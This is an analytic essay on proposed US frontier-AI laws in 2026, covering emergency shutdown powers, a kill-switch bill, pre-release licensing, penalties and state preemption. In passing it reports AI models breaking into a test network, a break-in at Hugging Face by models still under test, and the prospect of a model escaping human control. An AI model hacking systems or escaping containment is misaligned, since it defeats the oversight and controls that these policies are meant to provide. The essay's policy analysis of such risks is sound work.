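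These safeguards take time, and there may be little time in an AI emergency. GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into Britain's hardened test network in less than a day, so a similar agent running uncontrolled on the internet could do serious damage overnight. A jailbreak that helps people make a pathogen could spread as quickly as people can message it to each other.

How much delay is acceptable depends on the size of the possible catastrophe. Take again an invented model worth $20 billion a year to society, or about $55 million a day, and value a life at $10 million. If a shutdown removes the whole risk, it is worth its cost when the daily probability of catastrophe is above these levels:

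| Catastrophe | Cost | Break-even probability per day |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage at the bill's threshold | $1 billion | 5.5%, or about 1 in 18 |
| 10,000 deaths | $100 billion | About 1 in 1,800 |
| 10 million deaths | $100 trillion | About 1 in 1.8 million |

Many people would want a lower limit where lives are at stake, but the differences are so large that the conclusion still holds. The Secretary should act on a possible pandemic before hearing from the developer, even if the evidence is thin. For a cyberattack that might cost $1 billion, waiting two days to hear from the developer usually costs less than a mistaken shutdown. Section 8 uses the same trigger for both. It could instead let the Secretary skip notice on thin evidence when many lives are at risk, and require signs of an attack under way when the danger is only to property.

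An order also can't help until officials know about the problem, and OpenAI may have taken weeks to discover the Medicare breach. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, sought to add containment language in response to the Hugging Face break-in, and he wanted a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In a case like that, good containment would help more than a faster order, because it would keep the model from getting out while officials were still learning what had happened.

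### The "kill switch" bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill with a rival shutdown power on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

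The bill would also require companies to build the switch, with a penalty of up to $2 million a day for those that don't. This fills a gap in section 8, which assumes that the developer can obey. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a model that has escaped human control. A company running copies of a model in several data centres might need to have practised shutting them down.

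The bill leaves much of its scope to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, which would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents are covered. CISA knows how to respond to cyberattacks, so it is a sensible choice for dealing with a rogue hacking agent but a less obvious one for a model that gives advice about biological viruses.

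Congress would have to reconcile the two bills before passing both. Under the FRONTIER Act, another law can authorise a restriction on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only if it expressly refers to section 8. Without such a reference, a company could refuse a Homeland Security order and argue that only the Commerce Secretary may issue it. A court shouldn't have to settle that question while the model is running. It would be simplest to keep the duty to build a switch and give one department the power to order its use.

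### Two think-tank proposals

The June shutdown also led writers at two Washington think tanks to propose procedures. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, written by Maldonado for the Center for Data Innovation, starts from the way software companies already handle security flaws. The government would describe the jailbreak to the developer in confidence and set a deadline for repairing the safeguards and verifying the repair. Officials would restrict the model only if this failed, and would begin with narrow steps such as extra safeguards on one kind of request. The Atlantic Council article focuses on public criteria and on separating the people who evaluate a model from those who restrict it.

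| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Maldonado | Atlantic Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for a shutdown | Imminent catastrophic risk | Failed repair, or a credible risk of catastrophic harm | Written finding of broad, ongoing harm |
| Who evaluates the model | The Secretary, who consults the Under Secretary | Regulators | CAISI |
| Before the order | Notice and a chance to repair, unless too urgent | Written notice and a set time for repair | A notice period fixed in public criteria |
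| Expiry | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final | No figure | 30 days, unless renewed on new evidence |
| Notice to Congress | 3 days | – | 48 hours |

Maldonado's process suits most jailbreaks, since the developer is usually the only one who can fix them. It also protects cooperation, because companies may report fewer flaws if reporting one means losing their product. But a set time for repair does little when a model has escaped. The process also needs an agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Maldonado suggests a public rating system modelled on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the standard catalogue of software flaws. That catalogue mainly identifies flaws, and a separate system rates their severity, so an AI version would need both.

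Maldonado would also make the government show that a dangerous ability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign models before it restricts an American one. Anthropic made a similar argument about the Fable jailbreak. Section 8 leaves unclear whether availability in other models matters. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if the help is "not publicly available", which could exclude help that a rival model gives to anyone who asks. Yet a separate exclusion covers information that people can find elsewhere only if the source is "other than a foundation model".

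An absolute rule of this kind would be unwise. Another model may have the same ability but perform less reliably, and if several models are equally dangerous, it may be right to restrict all of them. It would be enough to require the Secretary to compare the model with its rivals in the written finding. That would make it hard for the Secretary to shut down one company's product over an ability that its competitors' products also have.

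The Atlantic Council proposal is stricter about who must agree. CAISI would evaluate the model, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict it only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. If Anthropic is right that CAISI's researchers thought Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, there might have been no finding in June, and therefore no order. Requiring a finding is better protection than the consultation in section 8, although CAISI is part of the same department and the Secretary could pressure it. CAISI is also underfunded and has no confirmed director, according to the article.

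Its ground for a shutdown, a finding of "broad, ongoing harm," is too narrow, however. It would not cover a model that has just started giving people correct instructions for making a virus, because nobody has been hurt yet. The proposal for public criteria is stronger. The June executive order relies on a classified benchmark to select models for review, and a developer can't plan around a standard it has never seen. The tests could stay secret where necessary, as long as the level of danger that leads to a restriction is public.

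For open-weight models, which nobody can recall, Maldonado would put any required evaluation before publication instead.

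## Government approval before release

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a developer may release its model unless the Commerce Secretary finds that the model threatens a catastrophe. A licensing law instead requires the developer to convince the government that its model is safe enough before releasing it.

The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a model scores badly on a test of biological weapons skills, but officials suspect that the developer didn't try hard to bring out its full ability. Under section 8 the model goes on sale because suspicion isn't enough to stop it, while under a licensing law it stays off the market because the developer hasn't proved its case. If officials delay, the model still comes out under section 8, but leaving a licence application undecided in effect bans the model without an order that anyone could challenge.

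### The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and would have independent verification organizations evaluate it. Early coverage of the bill leaves out the deadline for a decision, the grounds for refusal and the right of appeal, which will largely determine how strict the licence is. A licence required only for release would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models that carried it out.

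The SAFE AI Act would start earlier, with government evaluators testing a model before its developer used it in-house as well as before release. Its sponsors released the draft text on 2 December, in a statement that Targeted News Service carried. Hashim and colleagues write that the draft would require models to meet government safety standards and would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

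This bill is less clear about who bears the burden. Maloy said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. That suggests a licence, which the Secretary would have to grant before release. If the Secretary instead has to act to stop a release, a model that meets the standards can be released without approval.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it will fall by a factor of about five in those 18 months.

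### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

Under the SAFE AI Act, but neither of its rivals, CAISI could also make developers set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The worry behind this power is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build the next one. If that happens quickly, a safety review may be out of date before officials finish it.

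A limit on inputs is easier to check but may not limit much. Suppose CAISI lets a developer double its training compute each year, while better algorithms make each operation three times as useful. The developer's effective compute then grows sixfold a year. If automated research raises the yearly gain from algorithms to tenfold, effective compute grows twentyfold a year while the developer still obeys the limit. The limit would be weakest in the situation it is meant for, unless CAISI could measure algorithmic progress inside the company and tighten the limit in response.

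Capabilities are the right thing to limit, but a developer can't measure them until it has trained the model. Scores can also jump between models. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Britain's Zero Energy network, while its successor GPT-6 Astra did so in every finished run, and those results don't give a usable rate of growth. A statute would probably work better if it required developers to train in stages, test the model after each stage, and get CAISI's permission to continue if a score rose by more than an agreed amount. If CAISI refused, it could cite a specific result for the developer to respond to.

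### Government consent without a licence

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review before release, and the order does not make release depend on the result.

In practice, the government has gone further than the order. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes OpenAI's announcement that, at the government's request, it was starting with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned open access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The think tank concludes that the episode formalised government approval of frontier models.

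"Formalised" is too strong. OpenAI's statements document a request and the company's decision to comply, and a news report describes the approval, but neither source shows that OpenAI had a legal duty to wait. Still, any developer that receives such a request now knows what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June and has reason to fear refusing.

Informal consent also doesn't protect the company that receives it. The government had reportedly approved Fable 5 before Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted it. If Anthropic had held a formal licence, section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act would normally have given it notice and a chance to comply before the restriction. Companies currently face some of the delay of a licensing system without its deadlines or written reasons, so even someone who dislikes licensing might prefer a statute.

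### From the licensing proposals of 2023 to Anthropic's draft

The best-known early case for approval is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that models spread quickly. All three are reasons to act before release. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a regulator to enforce them, possibly through licences. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly supported licensing that year.

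Members of Congress have since proposed several versions. A Senate bill from the 2023–2024 Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would require developers only to take the test, a much lighter burden than having to pass it.

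The incidents of summer 2026 revived the stricter idea. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that included a power to block unsafe models. Two days later, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies sent Senate leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026), asking for binding standards set by the government and more examination of models before developers deploy them "both internally and externally".

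Anthropic has campaigned for its Advanced AI Framework since June, and in October Politico obtained a draft bill based on it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe, which the draft defines much as SB 53 does.

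Anthropic proposes compulsory testing but leaves the burden of proof with the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That is plausible, because Lutnick didn't have to show an imminent catastrophe when he used export controls. But his order also shows why a company would want a higher bar. An imminence test is reasonable for a model that officials can withdraw later, but it is a poor fit for publishing weights, because nobody can reverse that. The case for requiring approval before release is much stronger there.

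### What a delay costs

Opponents of licensing mostly worry about delay. The cost of a delay depends on what people can use in the meantime. If the hypothetical model from earlier is worth $20 billion a year to society, and its predecessor already provides $18 billion of that, each day of review costs $2 billion / 365, or about $5.5 million. The table shows how much a review must lower the chance of a catastrophe to be worth that cost, again valuing a life at $10 million.

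| Length of review | Benefit lost | $1 billion cyberattack | 10,000 deaths | 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $164 million | 16 percentage points | 1 in 600 | 1 in 600,000 |
| 60 days | $329 million | 33 percentage points | 1 in 300 | 1 in 300,000 |
| 10 months | $1.7 billion | Never worth it | 1 in 60 | 1 in 60,000 |

A month's review is easy to justify for a model that might help cause a pandemic, but hard to justify if the worst it could do is a cyberattack at the statutory threshold. The calculation leaves out the harm of delaying a model that finds software flaws. Defenders would have to wait to use it, while attackers might use foreign models that the review doesn't delay.

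It also assumes that every developer already has an approved model to sell. A company that does loses only the improvement from its new model while it waits for approval, but a newcomer has nothing else to sell. Licensing would therefore favour established companies even if officials treated every application identically, which is relevant to judging OpenAI's early support for it.

Another objection is that nobody knows which tests a model should have to pass. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends private verifiers over government testing by arguing that "the tests don't exist yet". Some tests do exist for hacking and biology, but the objection is mostly right for loss of control. A licensing office would have to either refuse every model for lack of proof or approve models on evidence it knows is weak.

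A licensing requirement gives officials leverage they never have to put in writing. The resulting political pressure should worry everyone else more than it worries applicants whose models resemble ones already approved. In February, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its contract restrictions and had to threaten the company publicly. With a licence application pending, an official could have made the same demand by phone and delayed the application.

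### How long drug approval takes

Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unless the agency objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the agency's approval before selling a new drug.

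The FDA can refuse to approve a drug because the company hasn't supplied enough information to show that it is safe, even if nothing shows that it is dangerous. The FDA then sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company can fix them and resubmit.

| Decision | Usual or actual time | If the agency misses its deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Starting trials in people | 30 days | The trial may begin |
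| Selling a new drug, standard review | About 12 months, including a 60-day check that the application is complete | The company still can't sell it |
| Selling a new drug, priority review | About 8 months, including the same check | The same |
| Emergency authorisation of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, 2020 | 21 days | The same |

Much of the difference came from funding. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in exchange for target dates for its decisions. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. But Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a target date were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed some of their data.

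Even an eight-month review would be far too long for a frontier model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a review of GPT-5.6 as long as a standard drug review would still be running after two successors had appeared. Longer reviews would also add to officials' workload. If five developers each submitted six versions a year, officials would have two or three models under review at any time if each review took 30 days, but 25 if each took ten months.

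Aviation, another common comparison, has a slower approval process and shows how approving updates can go wrong. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012 and received it in 2017, as an amendment to the approval of a 1960s design. Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the regulator's behalf. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and investigators traced both partly to flight-control software that regulators had not fully understood. A licensing law for AI would need a rule for when an update requires a new approval, and someone other than the developer should apply that rule.

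### Refusals, deadlines and silence

A refusal should identify the test, the result and the evidence that would change the decision. A developer can do more with "The filter let through 12% of the requests in this set, and we would accept 1%" than with "The model may assist cyberattacks." The Administrative Procedure Act requires only brief grounds, which can be vague, and courts will rarely overturn a finding that the evidence was insufficient. The licensing statute would therefore have to require this detail.

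It also needs a deadline, because under the general law judges have often tolerated waits of years. A court can order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed, but can't dictate what the decision will be. The deadline could be 30 days, with one extension of 30 more if officials explain in writing what they still need to find out. That would allow time for most of the testing that the EU's Code of Practice envisages.

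It is harder to decide what should happen if the agency misses its deadline. In the framework OpenAI proposed in June, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. An administration that disliked the law could also defeat it by not hiring anyone. But if a missed deadline counts as a refusal, the same understaffing would block every new model in the country.

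The FDA's two defaults suggest a compromise. A developer that has heard nothing by the deadline could offer the model to a limited group of vetted users, with its safeguards on, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. General release and publication of the weights would still need a decision, and a court could order one within two weeks. The limited release is riskier than a small drug trial because a model can do damage far beyond its users, so officials should be able to stop it too if they give reasons.

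Approval can also come with conditions, such as a stricter filter for biology or a new test after three months. These let officials approve most of a model's uses while they examine the rest. The statute should allow only conditions that reduce catastrophic risk. Otherwise, a licensing office could demand favours from every applicant. Anthropic, for example, had promised the government computing power for research when Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable.

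A developer that is refused approval needs a quicker appeal than a court can offer. Anthropic waited 205 days for the D.C. Circuit, and a refused model would probably be obsolete after a wait that long. A panel of technical experts from outside the licensing office could rerun the disputed test in a week or two. The courts could then handle questions they are better at answering, such as whether the office followed its own procedure or punished a company for its politics.

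## Penalties, the regulator and the place of state law

A company can still profit from breaking a frontier AI statute if the fine is small or nobody collects it. The United States also has to decide whether states or the federal government should enforce such rules, because Congress can override the state laws already in force.

### What a 30-day breach would cost

The maximum penalty for a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue that breaks one duty for 30 days varies widely by law. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's limit is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so this developer could be fined up to $600 million. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts each day of a breach as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to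 $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Over 30 days, those limits would total $30 million and $300 million.

| Text | Maximum penalty | Share of yearly revenue | Time the company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duty | $30 million | 0.15% | 13 hours |
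| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | $300 million | 1.5% | 5.5 days |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

The state figures count the whole breach as one violation. California's attorney general could try to split a long breach into several violations, but SB 53 doesn't make each day a separate one.

Whether these penalties deter a company depends on what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose its new model would add $2 billion a year in revenue, half of it profit, and its safety framework requires another month of work before release. Releasing the model 30 days early would earn about $82 million in profit. Both state penalties and the ordinary federal one are far below that, so they would not deter the company even if it were certain to pay. The EU's maximum fine would deter a company that saw at least a 14% chance of paying it, though the Commission has yet to fine anyone under these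 rules. The fine for violating an emergency order would require at least a 27% chance, but officials would easily notice a forbidden model on public sale. Wilful disobedience can also bring up to 10 years in prison, a penalty the company cannot bear on an executive's behalf.

The ordinary federal penalty of $30 million is better suited to enforcing procedural requirements, such as hiring an auditor or filing an incident report. Meeting these requirements costs far less than the fine, so few companies would risk it. Even California's $1 million penalty may be enough to make a company publish a document, but it is too little to make the company keep an expensive promise in that document.

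Fixed sums also weigh more heavily on developers with less revenue. For a frontier developer with $10 million in annual revenue, the same $30 million would be three years' revenue. A percentage of revenue solves that problem but doesn't work for a lab with no revenue, which would face at most €15 million in the EU even if it spent $1 billion a year on AI. A statute could set the maximum at a percentage of revenue or of AI spending, whichever is larger. The FRONTIER Act already defines AI spending for its coverage test, so drafters would need to add only a few words.

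### Four regulators

| | Who controls it | Staff and money | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025, for the whole AI Act | The Commission writes detailed rules and imposes fines itself |
| California | The governor appoints the head of the Office of Emergency Services; voters elect the attorney general | SB 53 sets aside no money for either | The first receives reports; the second sues |
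| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints | The office can charge developers fees | It can write some rules; the attorney general sues |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary for AI Security | No budget in the bill | The Under Secretary writes rules; federal or state attorneys general sue |

None of the four is as independent as a central bank. The AI Office comes closest to having a specialist staff, and in 2025 the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety. But the Commission also negotiates trade with Washington, so it has reasons unrelated to safety to be lenient with an American company. California's attorney general doesn't answer to the governor, which helps if the governor is friendly with the industry, but as an elected prosecutor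 also has political ambitions.

Bullock argues that the federal government has far more capacity than any state to write and administer complex technical rules. He doubts that a New York financial agency could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. He is probably right about the department as a whole, but the July bill gives its new office very few resources. Within 180 days, the office would have to write three sets of rules, all after public comment, and open a channel for incident reports.

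The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill authorises no funding for CAISI, whereas its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year. The bill requires large developers to register each year, name their main owners and pay a fee, but the fees can cover only the cost of the register. The penalty for failing to register is just $10,000 a day, or $300,000 for a 30-day breach.

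More money wouldn't make the regulator independent. Under the June draft, too, the Secretary would have appointed CAISI's director, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the current Secretary, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. But Bullock thinks it might be worth creating the legal powers now, for a time when officials want to use them. That is a good argument as long as the statute doesn't also preempt state laws that somebody is enforcing.

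The July bill has one useful protection against an idle regulator. State attorneys general who sign up to receive federal reports can sue for the federal penalties and for injunctions, except over emergency orders. But if the US Attorney General sues over the same violation, the state's case has to stop while the federal one is pending. A federal government that wanted to shield a company could file a case and then not pursue it. A judge should be able to lift the stay if the federal case isn't progressing.

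### The Great American AI Act's bargain

The first federal draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June, included preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, as part of a compromise. Obernolte had supported a 2025 proposal to block most state AI laws, which in Bullock's words would have put "essentially nothing" in their place. Trahan had wanted more oversight. Obernolte accepted federal duties for frontier developers in return for Trahan's agreement to a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

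It was unclear how much that phrase covered. Some commentators thought it would displace only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expects that courts would have read it more broadly, by looking at what a law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. Courts could likewise strike down a state rule about chatbots if a company could obey it only by changing how it trains a model.

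On that reading, the freeze would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and a California law on disclosing training data. It might also have displaced child-safety rules for chatbots in Idaho and elsewhere. The draft contained no comparable rules, since its main duties concerned catastrophic risk. Bullock called its federal framework the best yet proposed but still judged that the draft would do more harm than good. He worried more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks grew.

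### The July clause and the bills that followed

Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act is much narrower. It stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI, and their laws protecting children. California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue, because it relies on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, welcomed the narrower clause in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

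The clause is also permanent, whereas the June freeze would have expired after three years. And it has some odd effects:

- The word "new" is ambiguous. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as displaced, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. But California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 aren't new.
- The ban on state incident reporting covers any AI model, while the federal duty to report covers only frontier models. California could not extend its reporting rules to a developer just below 10^26 operations, and no federal rule would apply to that developer either.
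- On a literal reading, a state could require developers to keep dangerous models in a sandbox, because containment is not one of the three areas. It could not require them to report an escape.

The last of these looks unintentional. If the aim is to spare companies conflicting safety rules, it makes little sense to forbid the lighter duty and permit the heavier one.

The bills of late 2026 (the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act) would leave stronger state laws in place. A drafter still has to define "stronger", because a state law might set a shorter reporting deadline than the federal law but define an incident more narrowly. The simplest rule is to preserve every state duty that a company can obey while also obeying the federal ones, so that nobody has to rank whole statutes.

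The election results have made another broad freeze less likely. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. But President Trump can still veto a bill, so a federal statute may need some concession to supporters of a single national rule.

### One national rule or state floors

The sponsors of the July bill argued that uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state regulations, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Obernolte said developers needed "clear rules of the road". Supporters of the June draft similarly argued that consistent national standards would support innovation better than fragmented ones, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. OpenAI's proposed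 federal framework would also displace state AI laws.

For frontier developers, the patchwork of state laws is so far a weak argument for federal preemption. The transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical, and they apply to a few very rich companies. A developer that must report an incident within 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another can send both reports within 72 hours. The argument would be much stronger if states began to license or restrict models, because a developer can't sensibly train a separate model for each state, and the strictest state would in effect set the rules for the whole country.

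State officials argue the opposite from experience, because states have legislated while Congress hasn't. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A floor lets a state respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress, whereas under a ceiling, a federal statute written for the models of 2026 could remain the only rule long after it was out of date.

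Bullock and Americans for Responsible Innovation would each accept some preemption of state law. Bullock thinks it would be reasonable to trade the state laws on catastrophic risk for strong federal versions of the same duties, and nothing else. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks a federal bill should displace no state law on frontier AI unless it meets every condition on a list of minimum requirements. Even then, the group thinks people should remain free to sue under state law, and compliance with the federal framework should not protect a company from liability.

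Their position seems right insofar as a state duty is worth giving up only for a federal duty that does the same job. We can't tell from the preemption clause alone whether a federal duty does.

### The gap in the July text

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no starting date of its own, so it would apply from the day the bill became law, but many of the federal duties would start later. Suppose the July text became law on 1 July 2027 and courts accepted the sponsors' view of which state laws it displaces.

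| Duty | State laws displaced | Federal duty begins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents to the government | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | When the reporting channel opens, due by 28 December 2027 | Up to 180 days |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | 1 July 2028 | One year |
| Hire an outside auditor | SB 315, from 1 January 2028 | 1 July 2028 | Six months |

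Some federal rules would apply at once. Developers would have to publish transparency reports and tell law enforcement about incidents that put lives in imminent danger. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders. But the transparency report is supposed to describe risk assessments made under the developer's framework, and no law would require a framework for the first year.

Developers could release several new models in a year. During the gap, a developer could drop a promise from its framework and release a model that the old version would have required it to hold back, without breaking any framework law. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in might go unreported, since the federal duty to report applies only through a channel that might not exist yet. Because the clause also forbids states from *enforcing* their laws, California might have to abandon a case over a promise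 broken before the federal bill passed.

The gap could also last longer than the table shows. If the Under Secretary's office opened the reporting channel a year late, the state duty would be gone for that extra year too. Licensed verifiers, the part of the bargain that goes furthest beyond state law, would start work around the end of 2028 at the earliest.

Khan warned that under OpenAI's proposal, preemption could take effect quickly while the test methods and qualified assessors would take years to build. To prevent this gap, each state duty should lapse only when the matching federal duty is in force and companies have a working way to comply with it. If the regulator were late, state law would stay in place, and companies that wanted a single national rule would have a reason to lobby for the regulator's budget.

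The same clause should revive the state duty if a court strikes down the federal one. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July bill would displace named state laws even though its own provisions might not survive a legal challenge.
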